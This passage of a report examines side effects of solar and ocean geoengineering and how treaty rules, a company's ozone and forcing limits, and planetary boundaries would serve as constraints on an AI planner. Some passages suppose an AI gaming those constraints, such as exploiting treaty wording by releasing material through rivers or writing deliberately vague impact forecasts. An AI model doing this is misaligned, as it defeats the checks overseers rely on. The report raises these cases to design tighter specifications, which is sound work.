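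A planner could try to do better by moving the injection sites, but this gives it few controls. Researchers have identified three features of surface temperature that the choice of sites can adjust separately: the global average, the difference between the hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. Three controls cannot meet separate targets for dozens of countries. The best distribution of sulphur also depends on the climate model. To cool the planet evenly, an earlier experiment in CESM put about 60% of the sulphur at 15°S, while the same procedure in the British model put most of it at 30°N and 30°S. Haywood and colleagues conclude that nobody knows the best distribution for the real world.

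The models do give similar estimates of cooling, about 0.11°C for each million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Lee and colleagues are wary of that agreement because the models differ on how much light a tonne of sulphur blocks and how much cooling follows, and the two differences happen to cancel out. All four models also treat particles in a similar way, two share some code, and researchers have tested all of them against the Pinatubo eruption. An AI that counted agreement between models as evidence would be overconfident here.

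### Air pollution and solar power

The sulphur eventually comes down, but this fallout looks like one of the smaller dangers. Wang, Visioni and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality impacts of stratospheric aerosol injections are likely small*, ran the climate model CESM ten times with SAI and ten times without, and compared deaths from air pollution in the 2060s. SAI lowered the total by 0.4%, with individual runs ranging from −1.9% to +1.5%. Deaths from ozone near the ground fell by 1.3%, and deaths from fine particles rose by 0.9%.

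Sulphur from the stratosphere made up less than half of the extra particles. Changes in rainfall had more effect, because rain washes dust and other pollution out of the air. *Surface Air Quality*, part of a database kept by Reflective, a nonprofit that supports SAI research, cites an estimate that a tonne of sulphur released at ground level exposes people to about 25 times as much fine-particle pollution as a tonne released in the stratosphere.

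The evidence is limited, though. Wang's model leaves out nitrate particles, the main cause of extra pollution under SAI according to an earlier study. Reflective estimates a 10% to 50% chance that 0.5°C of cooling would raise pollution deaths by more than 2%.

Solar panels would lose some output because the particles scatter sunlight, which weakens the direct beam. Kebrich, Kamp and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems*, modelled 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, released at the equator to cool the planet by 2°C. Potential solar output fell by 0.25% a year in the tropics and by up to 4% in the far north. In northern Europe the summer loss reached 12%.

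They then designed the cheapest fully renewable energy system for each of 28 regions, with and without the dimming. Total costs changed by only −0.25% to +0.5%, because most regions could build a little more wind power and transmission. Mexico was the exception. Its solar output fell by only about 0.5%, but its cheapest system needed 165% more lithium-ion battery capacity. The researchers assumed that engineers would know about the dimming before they build, and left out any effect on wind and hydropower. A penalty seems to suit this side effect better than a constraint, since money can largely make up for it.

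### How marine cloud brightening differs

Marine cloud brightening works in the lower atmosphere, so it avoids the stratospheric heating and ozone loss that SAI causes. Its main problem is that the cooling would be patchy, because the salt particles last only days to weeks and do not travel far. To lower the global average temperature, ships would have to cool a few stretches of ocean very strongly.

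The effect of marine cloud brightening on rainfall depends on where the clouds are brightened as well as on how much cooling results. Cooling one patch of sea can alter the Walker circulation, in which air rises over warm tropical water and sinks over cooler water. Haywood and colleagues report that brightening clouds over the south-east Atlantic reduces rainfall in north-east Brazil and the Amazon, and that this result holds across models. In three models that spread the brightening over all the oceans between 30°N and 30°S, rainfall on land did not decrease significantly.

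The effect of a given dose is also much less certain than for SAI. For each million tonnes of salt a year, three models gave a forcing of −13, −23 and −140 milliwatts per square metre, a tenfold spread. A limit on the measured change in reflected sunlight would therefore be safer than a limit on tonnes of salt, which would do very little to constrain the effect. The particles also have to be the right size, because a few oversized ones can start rain and break up the cloud, which would let in more sunlight instead of less.

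The effect can also reverse with the season. In simulations of a large Icelandic eruption whose particles altered clouds in the same way, the Arctic cooled in summer but warmed in winter, when there was little sunlight to reflect and the thicker clouds trapped heat. A limit on the yearly average would not account for this winter warming.

### A company's list of limits

In April 2026, Waxman and colleagues published what is probably the most detailed set of numerical limits for SAI. All eight work for Stardust, a US–Israeli company that has raised $75 million to develop an SAI system. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that the company wants governments as customers. Stardust also uses the limits to guide its research.

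| Quantity | Requirement | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Average ozone between 60°N and 60°S | Changes by at most 1 DU | It varies naturally by more than 3 DU from year to year |
| Ozone at higher latitudes in spring | Changes by at most 3 DU | It varies naturally by 20–30 DU |
| Other stratospheric gases, through direct contact with particles | Change by at most 0.01 DU, or 1% for those containing chlorine or bromine | 0.01 DU is a few per cent of the normal amount of several important gases |
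| Temperature of the tropical lower stratosphere | Changes by at most 1.5 K | Past changes of similar size had limited observed effects |
| Forcing from altered high clouds | At most 10% of the particles' direct forcing | The total forcing stays predictable |
| Average forcing in each hemisphere | Predicted and controlled to better than 0.2 watts per square metre | Unplanned shifts in tropical rain stay small |
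| Forcing after injections stop | Falls by a factor of e in about a year and is negligible after about five | Operators can shut the system down quickly |

Ozone has the strictest limits. The planetary boundary would allow average ozone to fall by another 8.7 DU, while Stardust's researchers would allow 1 DU. Their comparison with natural variation is weaker than it looks, because natural swings go both up and down and average out over time, while an SAI programme could keep ozone 1 DU lower for as long as it ran. The 1 DU limit is also slightly below the smallest trend that instruments can currently detect. Kushnir, who helped write the list, argues in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) that engineered particles could help to build the missing measurement tools.

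These ozone limits nearly rule out sulphur dioxide. If 0.5°C of cooling reduces spring ozone over Antarctica by 60 DU, and the loss shrinks in proportion to the dose, then a limit of 3 DU allows only about 0.03°C of cooling. This is a rough calculation, and the limit would allow more cooling as chlorine declines. But a government adopting this list today would need a different particle, and Stardust is developing one.

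The temperature limit, given in kelvin (the same size as degrees Celsius), rests partly on the heating that followed the eruptions of Pinatubo and El Chichón. Waxman and colleagues use a figure of 0.31 parts per million of extra water vapour per kelvin of heating, which gives about 0.5 parts per million at the limit. That figure has an uncertainty of 0.39, so the upper end of its range would give about twice as much. They expect 1.5 K of heating to weaken the Hadley circulation, the overturning of air between the tropics and subtropics, by no more than 1%, whereas unchecked warming would weaken it by about 7% by the end of the century.

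Requiring forcing to fade makes mistakes easier to reverse. If forcing falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) each year, the fraction left after $t$ years is $e^{-t}$, or 37% after one year and 0.7% after five. But particles that disappear this quickly would make an accidental halt more dangerous, so the researchers require that operators be able to phase the system out over years to a decade and avoid termination shock.

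The proposed limits for human health come from chemical regulation. The particles must pass standard toxicity tests, and people's exposure should typically be 100 to 1,000 times lower than the highest concentration that did no harm in those tests. The factor of 100 allows tenfold for differences between species and tenfold for differences between people. An established rule like this is easier to justify than a new threshold.

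### No limits on the climate itself

The list sets no limit on how much rain a region may lose or how far the Arctic may depart from its target temperature. It sets no limit on crop losses either, because current studies commonly predict no significant change in global harvests. For the climate, Waxman and colleagues instead ask for controllability, meaning that operators must be able to release particles at a similar rate in any 20° band of latitude, predict the resulting forcing to within 10%, and change it substantially within a month. They call the choice of forcing pattern "beyond the scope of this paper".

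A company has good reasons not to choose the pattern. No small experiment can show how the global climate would respond, and natural variation could hide the effects of a real programme for years. Even with perfect forecasts, somebody would have to decide which harms matter most. But leaving the pattern out creates a large gap in the list for anyone who wants to use it as a constraint set.

The requirement on hemispheric forcing concerns how accurately the forcing is controlled. It does not cap the difference between the hemispheres, and Waxman and colleagues explicitly allow deliberate differences. A planner that chose to cool the northern hemisphere by 1 watt per square metre more than the southern one, and hit that target exactly, would meet the requirement. If the earlier estimate scales proportionally, this difference would move tropical rain south by about 1°, or 110 km, and change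 the monsoon index by 3.5%.

An AI that adjusts a running programme could use much of this list directly, since people would already have chosen the pattern. An AI that designs the programme would also need limits on rainfall and temperature in each region, which people would have to agree on first. Marine cloud brightening would need a different list. Stardust's researchers set no requirements for control by longitude, because stratospheric winds spread particles around the globe, but whether brightening marine clouds reduces rain in the Amazon depends on the longitude where it is done.

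### What independent scientists think of the list

Marianna Linz, a specialist in stratospheric physics and head of research at Reflective, said in SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* that many of the requirements were reasonable but that the thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary". She also pointed out that the list mistakenly treats temperature across the whole tropical lower stratosphere as what controls water vapour, when only the temperature in a narrow part of it does. A plan could therefore keep the broad average below 1.5 K and still overheat that narrow region.

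Other critics object that Stardust wrote the limits itself. In *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM*, the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering's main complaint is that nobody independent checks whether Stardust meets its own requirements, and that the company has a financial incentive to conclude that its technology should be used. The nonprofit fears that public debate will shift from what the standards should be to whether Stardust meets the ones it wrote. It acknowledges in *Reading the Signals* that Stardust's policy paper calls deployment "premature".

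The critics' first complaint about secrecy is now partly out of date, because Stardust revealed in May 2026 that its particles consist of amorphous silica, a common food additive, and calcium carbonate. The laboratory study by Lostier and colleagues, which Stardust co-wrote with the French institute IMT Nord Europe, supports the choice of silica. The researchers exposed four minerals to gases found in the stratosphere and measured how much gas stuck to each. At stratospheric concentrations, amorphous silica held about ten thousand times less hydrogen chloride than calcite, a form of calcium carbonate, so it should release much less ozone-destroying chlorine.

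Those hydrogen chloride measurements were made at 23°C, far warmer than the stratosphere. Ali Akherati, also of Reflective, raised a more serious problem in SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*. Sulphuric acid already in the stratosphere would condense onto the particles, giving them a surface like that of sulphate droplets. Keith and Visioni, two academics who have long worked on SAI, had made the same point before the company named its materials, and called it "nonsense" to claim that any particle could be inert there. They prefer sulphate because scientists have studied it for a century and are less likely to have missed something. Neither they nor Reflective opposes SAI research. Visioni, who also works for Reflective, co-wrote three of the studies used above.

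Sandro Vattioni of ETH Zurich thinks Stardust is concentrating on the wrong hazard. He says surface chemistry is not among sulphate's most critical drawbacks, and the main advantage of solid particles would be less heating of the stratosphere. If he is right, the list is strictest where Stardust expects its product to do best. The product might still fail the ozone limits if Akherati is right about the acid coating. Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, says the company will open its work to independent validation against the list.

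## Side effects of ocean interventions, and the tests set by ocean law

Ocean interventions seem to have no counterpart to Stardust's list of numerical limits for SAI. Scientists can describe the main side effects of adding iron or alkaline material to the sea, but they have measured few of them at any useful scale. Unlike SAI, ocean interventions do have a treaty text written for deciding whether a particular intervention may go ahead.

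### Iron fertilisation

In the Southern Ocean and parts of the Pacific, plankton leave a lot of nitrogen and phosphorus in the water because they run out of iron first. Adding iron lets them use the rest. Several side effects come from the same process that makes the method work, so better engineering cannot remove them.

The nitrogen and phosphorus would otherwise have fed plankton elsewhere. Some Southern Ocean surface water sinks, travels towards the equator and resurfaces decades later. If it carries fewer nutrients, tropical plankton grow less, and so do the fish that depend on them. Researchers call this nutrient robbing.

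Bacteria use up oxygen when they break down sinking plankton. In the standard recipe for plankton, 106 atoms of carbon go with 16 of nitrogen and one of phosphorus, and breaking down that much material takes about 138 molecules of oxygen. By weight, each tonne of carbon that decomposes at depth costs the water about

$$\frac{138 \times 32}{106 \times 12} \approx 3.5$$

tonnes of oxygen. A plan that sends more carbon down will therefore remove more oxygen. Where oxygen runs low, some bacteria also make more nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas roughly 270 times as strong as carbon dioxide over a century.

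Trick and colleagues (2010), in *Iron enrichment stimulates toxic diatom production*, added iron to water from the north-east Pacific. The alga *Pseudo-nitzschia*, which scientists had thought harmless in the open ocean, produced the nerve poison domoic acid. The poison also helped it outcompete other plankton. In coastal waters, blooms of its relatives have seriously harmed marine life.

The most instructive field experiment is probably LOHAFEX, which Indian and German researchers carried out in the South Atlantic in early 2009. They added two tonnes of iron on two occasions to the core of an eddy, which kept the water together, and followed the 300-square-kilometre patch for 39 days. *Iron fertilization enhanced net community production but not downward particle flux* (Martin and colleagues, 2013) reports that plankton growth doubled, but no more carbon sank than in the unfertilised water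 nearby. The water held too little silicic acid for diatoms, the glass-shelled algae that make up many of the blooms that sink, and small crustaceans grazed heavily on the other plankton.

This result fits the wider pattern described in the UN's World Ocean Assessment, whose 2026 chapter *Geoengineering* concludes that fertilisation reliably makes plankton grow but that researchers have not generally seen more carbon reach the deep ocean. An AI that judged its progress by chlorophyll, which satellites can measure cheaply, would have counted LOHAFEX as a success.

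An experiment with four tonnes of iron could not show effects on distant fisheries, so the evidence on large-scale side effects comes from models. Oschlies, Koeve and colleagues (2010), in *Side effects and accounting aspects of hypothetical large-scale Southern Ocean iron fertilization*, used a model that calculates the climate and the carbon cycle together. They calibrated the plankton's response with data from natural iron fertilisation.

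Over 100 years of fertilisation, the treated area took up an extra 73 billion tonnes of carbon. The ocean outside it released about 8% of that amount, and extra nitrous oxide offset roughly another 8%. Oxygen fell in the Southern Ocean, while the most oxygen-poor waters of the tropics shrank. Acidification slowed at the surface on global average, but it sped up at all depths in the Southern Ocean. A constraint on average surface acidity would therefore not have captured the faster acidification there.

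Tagliabue and colleagues (2023), in *Ocean iron fertilization may amplify climate change pressures on marine animal biomass*, linked a model of ocean chemistry and plankton to a model of marine animals and ran both under high greenhouse gas emissions. Warming already reduces the supply of nutrients to the tropical surface, because warm water floats on top and mixes less with the richer water below. In the simulations, fertilisation worsened this shortage and, within about twenty years, increased the losses of tropical marine animal life that warming was causing, especially in the coastal zones where countries control the fishing. It also removed very little carbon dioxide from the air. OSPAR, the treaty body that protects the north-east Atlantic, cites the study in its *Feeder Report 2026* (2026) when warning that fertilisation could disrupt fisheries.

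*Potential impacts of marine carbon dioxide removal on ocean oxygen* (2025), a newer study led by Oschlies, examines the obvious defence of these methods, that removing carbon dioxide should eventually help the sea keep its oxygen by limiting warming, since warm water holds less oxygen. In the simulations, fertilisation and similar biological methods made the ocean lose 4 to 40 times as much oxygen as the avoided warming saved.

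Some changes are hard to classify as harm. Wolff, Billett and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Natural Iron Fertilisation on Deep-Sea Ecology*, compared two sites at a depth of about 4,200 metres near the Crozet Islands in the southern Indian Ocean. Iron from the islands feeds the plankton above one site, while the water above the other is poor in iron. The seabed below the iron-rich water had more large animals, but the species were very different from those at the other site, and a few of them dominated. A constraint that forbade any fall in deep-sea biomass would allow a project to replace one community with the other.

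Iron can also harm coral reefs. *Iron (III) emissions from seawater desalination plants* describes how iron from shipwrecks in the Line Islands, in the tropical Pacific, turned reefs into cloudy water full of seaweed and bacterial mats. A specification for iron fertilisation should therefore limit how much iron may reach a reef, as well as how much a ship may release.

Planners would have to weigh all this against a modest benefit. A 2018 review, *Evaluating climate geoengineering proposals in the context of the Paris Agreement*, estimates that the maximum iron fertilisation could remove by 2100 is probably less than 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about ten years of current emissions.

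### Alkalinity enhancement

Adding alkaline material avoids most of the oxygen problem, because it does not depend on anything growing and rotting. Its side effects come from the chemistry of the water near the release and from impurities in the material.

Treated water becomes less acidic at once, but it can take months or years to absorb carbon dioxide from the air and return towards its normal pH. Organisms near the outlet are therefore exposed to a spike in pH well outside their normal range. Operators can reduce the spike by spreading the material over a larger area, but the World Ocean Assessment notes that this affects cost, monitoring and public acceptance.

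Too strong a dose can also defeat the purpose. Seawater contains a lot of calcium, and if it becomes alkaline enough, solid calcium carbonate forms:

$$\mathrm{Ca^{2+} + 2HCO_3^- \rightarrow CaCO_3 + CO_2 + H_2O}$$

Calcium carbonate precipitation uses up alkalinity and releases carbon dioxide, the opposite of what the operator wants. Moras and colleagues (2022), in *Ocean alkalinity enhancement – avoiding runaway CaCO3 precipitation*, dissolved two kinds of lime in seawater. Nothing precipitated at an aragonite saturation of about 5, but above 7, runaway precipitation removed more alkalinity than the lime had added. They calculated that this could cut the carbon dioxide absorbed per unit of added alkalinity from 0.8 to 0.1.

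This is one of the few cases where ocean research provides a number that could be used directly in a constraint. The number is an upper limit, whereas the planetary boundary for the same quantity is a lower limit of 2.86. If the lower limit were the only constraint, a plan to dump all the lime in one bay could pass. The upper limit also has to apply to the water beside the ship or pipe, because the solid will already have formed by the time currents dilute the plume.

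Trace metal contamination depends on the material used. Sodium hydroxide can be almost pure, but olivine, a common mineral that companies propose to grind up, contains nickel and iron. OSPAR describes early results from RETAKE, a project that studies the effects of adding alkaline minerals to coastal sediment. Metal release and carbon dioxide uptake both depended strongly on the mineral, the oxygen supply and the microbes present, so a dose that is safe at one site may be unsafe at another.

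Evidence on how raised alkalinity affects plankton is reassuring but sparse. The World Ocean Assessment cites two sets of small-scale experiments from 2022, which both found limited effects, and adds that researchers have done little other work on the ecology of raised alkalinity. Small enclosures also cannot contain much of a food web.

Sea trials are still tiny compared with what the climate would need. Grosselindemann (2026) simulated a standard scenario in which people add 0.14 quadrillion moles of alkalinity to the sea surface every year from 2026, and ran it to the year 2500. Supplying that alkalinity as sodium hydroxide would take about 5.6 billion tonnes a year. That is tens of millions of times the amount used in the field study with the red dye, which was 61,000 litres of solution, or well under 100 tonnes. OSPAR cites an estimate that capturing 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide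 a year by alkalinity enhancement could require 1,800 large facilities and leave 20 billion tonnes of solid by-products. A planner that tracked only seawater would miss the effects of those facilities and by-products on land.

Trials also face opposition. Planetary Technologies tested the method in Cornwall, England, through the local wastewater system. Its proposal for a follow-up trial attracted public concern, and the company withdrew the proposal until it could give the regulator more information. In October 2025 a group that includes PML Applications published a draft framework for monitoring such trials in phases, with a gate between phases (*The OAE framework is now open for public review*, 2025). Monitoring in phases suits this method because its effects vary widely from place to place.

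### Sinking seaweed and pumping up deep water

Seaweed sinking means growing or collecting seaweed and letting it fall to the deep seabed to store carbon. The method shares several hazards with iron fertilisation. Growing seaweed takes nutrients from plankton, and rotting seaweed takes oxygen from the water. The seaweed can also smother the seabed and carry species to places where they do not belong. In the north-east Atlantic, OSPAR counts at least 16 active projects that grow or sink biomass.

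Levin and colleagues (2023) warn in *Deep-sea impacts of climate interventions* that such schemes could damage deep-sea life before scientists understand it. Most deep-sea animals live on scarce food that sinks from above, in conditions that hardly change, so a sudden mass of seaweed would greatly disturb them, and few people would notice the damage.

Artificial upwelling uses pumps to bring nutrient-rich deep water to the surface. The World Ocean Assessment puts its potential at no more than 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The cold water also cools the air, but the heat goes into the ocean instead of leaving the planet. In *Climate engineering by artificial ocean upwelling* (2010), another model study led by Oschlies, stopping the pumps caused a form of termination shock, in which the surface warmed to slightly above the temperature it would have reached without pumping.

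### Harm that arrives late and far away

Water that leaves the Southern Ocean short of nutrients may not reach the tropical surface for decades, and by then an operator cannot replace the nutrients. SAI also has side effects far from the aircraft, but most begin within months, the particles fall out within a couple of years, and satellites and weather stations cover most of the places affected.

This makes an ocean programme hard to control by feedback once it is running. If depleted water took, for example, thirty years to reach a fishery, an AI that added iron every year and monitored the catch would see no sign of harm for thirty years. If it stopped as soon as the catch fell, another thirty years' worth of depleted water would already be on its way. A constraint on the measured catch would take effect far too late, so the limit has to apply to the nutrients leaving the fertilised area,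 or to a model's forecast of the catch.

The World Ocean Assessment notes that standard marine models do not represent the full variety of life, which may limit how well they simulate the effects of biological methods. It also describes monitoring at sea as currently too expensive at the scale of a full programme. Nobody has shown that existing sensors can measure the key quantities well enough beyond the release site.

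Even if the catch falls, the cause would be difficult to prove, because warming and overfishing can also reduce catches. A fishing community in West Africa might have to show that its losses came from iron added near Antarctica a generation earlier. When harms are delayed and distant, it seems fairer to make the operator show in advance that the project is safe. The law of the sea has moved toward requiring this.

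### What a project must show

The London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996 are treaties against dumping waste at sea. In October 2013 the parties to the Protocol adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering. They define this as deliberate intervention in the marine environment to manipulate natural processes that could have harmful effects, especially if these could be "widespread, long lasting or severe".

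Under the amendment, countries must not allow anyone to place matter in the sea for a listed activity unless the activity's entry provides for a permit. Ocean fertilisation is the only activity listed so far, and countries may permit it only for legitimate scientific research. An annex sets out how to assess an application.

| Stage | What the project must provide | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|
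| Description | Purpose, methods, scale, location and materials, with funding secured in advance | The authority must refuse a permit if the project is too poorly described to assess |
| Scientific merit | A question worth answering, a reason why other methods will not do, peer review and a commitment to publish | The project does not count as legitimate research |
| Consultation | Notice to countries that the project may affect, and a plan for continuing talks | The authority cannot issue a permit |
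| Expected effects | An "Impact Hypothesis" covering health, ecosystems and other uses of the sea | If too little is known to determine the likely effects, the application goes no further |
| Monitoring | Baseline measurements, control sites and a contingency plan | Results that contradict the hypothesis may lead the operator to stop |

The annex contains no numerical limit on oxygen loss, toxins, acidity or anything else. Before issuing a permit, the authority has to find that the project will prevent pollution or reduce it to a minimum "as far as practicable". Two careful regulators could reach different decisions on the same application, and an AI planner could not turn the phrase into a constraint until someone decided what is practicable.

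But any specification for an AI could borrow two features of the annex. The more important one is that the annex treats missing knowledge as a reason in itself to refuse a plan. In an ordinary constraint set, a plan passes unless it breaks a limit, so a harm that nobody has studied does not count against it. The annex's rule would have stopped the plan to use Russell's catalyst if nobody could say what the reaction did to the air.

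The other feature is the Impact Hypothesis, a short statement of what the project is expected to do to the sea, where and for how long. Monitors compare their measurements with this forecast, so an unexpected result in any variable they measure can halt the work, even if nobody had set a limit for it. An AI that writes its own hypothesis would have a reason to make it vague, since a forecast that oxygen will fall by "0% to 60%" is almost impossible to contradict. The annex calls for "reasonably conservative assumptions", which encourages predictions of greater harm but doesn't narrow the range. A specification for an AI should therefore also limit how wide the forecast range can be.

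The annex also deals with money, the issue that worried Stardust's critics. Economic interests must not influence the design, conduct or outcome of the research, and nobody should profit directly from the experiment or its results, though later income from patents is allowed. Ocean start-ups would struggle to meet these conditions. OSPAR reports that there were more than fifty by 2025 and that some sell carbon credits before removing any carbon.

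### Gaps in the wording

The amendment's wording leaves gaps that an optimiser could exploit. It defines fertilisation as activity whose main aim is to stimulate plankton growth. Ground olivine contains iron, so spreading it to raise alkalinity could also fertilise the water, but this would not count as fertilisation because the aim is different. The definition also covers only activities "undertaken by humans". A court would probably hold an AI's owner responsible, but the drafters in 2013 had no reason to consider a system that acts on its own.

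The amendment applies to matter released from vessels, aircraft and structures at sea. The Cornwall trial used a wastewater system on land, and OSPAR thinks operators may start adding alkaline material to rivers that carry it to the coast. A planner that treated the amendment as its only constraint would release material through a pipe or river instead of from a ship, with no benefit to the sea.

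Summaries of the amendment can also be misleading. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) explains that the amendment prohibits only listed activities, so it does not ban a technique that is missing from the list. IMO's *Marine geoengineering*, a web page of the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaties, instead describes the amendment as prohibiting all marine geoengineering except listed research. Engineers who encoded the web page's description would get a much stricter rule than the treaty's.

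### An amendment that is not yet in force

None of this is binding under international law yet, because the amendment needs acceptance from two-thirds of the Protocol's parties. *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (Dixon, 2025), an observer's account, reports nine of the 37 acceptances required. Three came in the previous year, and at that pace the amendment would enter into force in the mid-2030s. Until then, fertilisation falls under a non-binding 2008 resolution that allows only legitimate research, and a 2010 framework for assessing it. Some countries have set their own rules. Germany bans all marine geoengineering except research on fertilisation, although it is revising the law to allow research on other techniques.

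Since 2022 the parties have focused on four more techniques: alkalinity enhancement, biomass sinking, marine cloud brightening and making the sea surface more reflective. In 2023 they agreed that each could cause widespread, long-lasting or severe harm, and that countries should defer everything except legitimate research. In 2024, according to IMO, they chose the four for further legal and technical analysis. They have not added any to the list. Dixon reports a continuing debate about whether the parties can amend an amendment that is not yet in force.

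The 2025 *Statement on Marine Geoengineering* sets out the parties' planned work, including a resolution to clarify how the treaties apply, draft assessment frameworks for alkalinity enhancement, biomass sinking and reflective surfaces, and options for listing new techniques. The parties also want to agree on how to interpret the rule against financial gain. Their interpretation could decide whether a company that sells carbon credits can ever qualify as doing research. The working group was due to report back in October 2026.

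## Testing the planetary boundaries against known interventions

Scientists know roughly what could go wrong with SAI and the ocean methods, so these interventions make a good test of the planetary boundaries. If the boundaries miss these known hazards, they will probably also miss the hazards of interventions that an AI invents.

This test covers five plans: SAI spread evenly between the hemispheres, SAI in one hemisphere only, iron fertilisation, alkalinity enhancement, and growing crops for energy, then capturing the carbon dioxide when they burn and storing it underground. *Increased precipitation over land due to climate feedback of large-scale bioenergy cultivation* notes that modellers have widely adopted this last method in scenarios for meeting temperature targets.

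The entries in the table are inferences from the framework's definitions and the side effects already described, not measurements. They assume that each programme is large enough to affect the climate and that emissions stay the same with or without it. "Improved" means only that the variable moves in the safe direction. "Not measured" means that the programme probably affects the process but the variable would not show the effect.

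| Control variable | Balanced SAI | SAI in one hemisphere | Iron fertilisation | Alkalinity enhancement | Biomass crops with carbon storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air | Unchanged | Unchanged | Slightly improved | Improved | Improved, unless clearing the land releases more |
| Radiative forcing | Improved | Improved | Slightly improved | Improved | Improved, on the same condition |
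| Extinction rate | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Worsened |
| HANPP | Unchanged | Unchanged | Not measured | Not measured | Worsened |
| Forest left | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Worsened |
| River flow and soil moisture | Better in some places, worse in others | Probably worsened | Unchanged | Unchanged | Worsened |
| Nitrogen and phosphorus | Unchanged | Unchanged | Not measured | Unchanged | Worsened |
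| Aragonite saturation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Slightly improved | Improved | Slightly improved |
| AOD difference between hemispheres | Unchanged | Worsened if north, improved if south | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| AOD over South Asia | Worsened | Worsened if north | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Average ozone | Worsened | Worsened | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Novel entities | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Unchanged |

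Iron fertilisation worsens none of the framework's twelve variables, even though it removes oxygen from deep water and takes nutrients from distant fisheries. Biomass crops worsen five of them, so a planner that relied on the framework alone would treat iron fertilisation as much safer.

The reason is probably historical. Richardson and colleagues chose control variables to capture the most important human influence on each process, and so far that influence has come mostly from farming, fuel and industry. Growing biomass is a kind of farming, but nobody has yet fertilised an ocean on a large scale.

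### How the aerosol limit treats SAI

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) adds aerosols to the air, so the aerosol boundary should be the one it crosses. The 2009 and 2015 versions of the framework set no global value for that boundary. According to Kernel's *Setting the Aerosol Planetary Boundary* (2023), the "key clue" came from Govindasamy Bala's group at the Indian Institute of Science, which had been modelling how SAI might affect the monsoons. In one of the group's studies, releasing particles only into the northern stratosphere raised the difference in aerosol optical depth (AOD) between the hemispheres by about 0.25, and India faced persistent droughts. In another, a rise of 0.1 reduced average monsoon rain in the northern hemisphere by 7%. Richardson's team, which included Bala, set the boundary at 0.1 and the high-risk line at 0.25.

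The Earth Commission, the group of scientists behind the "safe and just" limits, used similar evidence but chose a different number. Rockström and colleagues also considered the eruptions of El Chichón and of Katmai, in Alaska, which produced AOD differences of 0.07 and 0.08. Rockström and colleagues judged that shifts in tropical rain might become disruptive above 0.15, but had low confidence in that figure. Bala, a co-author of the paper, told a geoengineering mailing list that they had inferred the limit partly from SAI models.

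A limit of 0.15 would let a northern programme add more than twice as much as a limit of 0.10 would. Today's difference is about 0.06, which leaves room for 0.09 under the higher limit and 0.04 under the lower one.

Both limits apply to the same quantity,

$$D = \tau_N - \tau_S,$$

where $\tau_N$ and $\tau_S$ are the average AOD of the northern and southern hemispheres. If a programme adds the same amount $x$ to both, then

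$$(\tau_N + x) - (\tau_S + x) = D,$$

and the reading stays the same, however large $x$ is.

In a simplified example, a planner must reduce human-caused radiative forcing from 3.1 watts per square metre to its boundary of 1.0. If an AOD of 0.1 causes a forcing of about −2.4 watts per square metre, as the earlier figures for Pinatubo imply, the planner must raise the global average AOD by about 0.09. The global average is now about 0.14, with a difference of 0.06 between the hemispheres, or roughly 0.17 in the north and 0.11 in the south.

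| Plan | North | South | Difference | Reading against the boundary of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 | Safe |
| Balanced | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 | Safe |
| North only | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.24 | Increasing risk, almost high risk |
| South only | 0.17 | 0.29 | −0.12 | Safe, unless the limit ignores the sign |

The variable works well for the northern programme. A rise of 0.18 puts it within 0.01 of the high-risk line and, if the effect on rain grows in proportion, would reduce rain in the northern monsoons by about 13%.

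The southern programme passes because −0.12 is less than 0.10. The framework's researchers had little reason to specify the sign, since the northern hemisphere has always been hazier. But Rockström and colleagues report that reflective particles reduce monsoon rain in whichever hemisphere has more of them. Southern Africa and northern Australia could therefore lose rain while the reading improved.

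A small dose of aerosol in the southern hemisphere might do some good. Richardson's team estimates that the difference between the hemispheres was about 0.03 before industrialisation, and that the extra northern haze has tended to push tropical rain southwards. Adding 0.03 to the south would restore the old difference. Only beyond that point would a further fall in the difference be misleading as a sign of improvement, and the present boundary does not mark that point. A better constraint would limit how far the difference moves from 0.03 in either direction. The present boundary is 0.07 above that level, so the matching lower limit would be −0.04.

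Even a two-sided limit would allow a balanced programme of any size, so the specification also needs a cap on total AOD or on the amount of cooling.

Balanced SAI does count against the framework's regional limit. AOD over South Asia is already 0.32, against a boundary of 0.25, and the balanced programme in the example would raise it to about 0.41. But that limit came from research on pollution near the ground. *A model based assessment of the regional safe aerosol boundary* tested it by raising AOD over South Asia from about 0.14 to 0.25 or 0.5 in a climate model, which reduced Indian rainfall by 10–20%. Earth Commission's *Aerosol boundary confirmed* (2026) presents this as support for the limit. It also suggests that the limit is not very cautious, since rainfall dropped enough to cause drought even at 0.25. A thin layer of particles around the whole planet may affect the monsoon quite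 differently from thick smoke over one region, so the same AOD need not do the same harm.

It is unclear how much, if at all, balanced SAI would harm the monsoons. Adeliyi and Akinsanola (2026), in *Sensitivity of projected Afro-Asian monsoon precipitation to solar radiation management*, found that in a scenario with very high emissions, SAI reduced both average and extreme monsoon rain across Africa and Asia, and the drop in extreme rain meant fewer people were exposed to downpours. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Does Not Cause Stronger Asian Monsoon Drying* compared SAI with greenhouse gas cuts that produced the same cooling, and none of its six models showed extra drying over the Asian monsoon region. The results are compatible because cooling a hot world by any method tends to reduce rain. But neither study's simulations would have changed the global aerosol variable much, since particles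 injected at the equator spread into both hemispheres.

### Cooling without removing carbon dioxide

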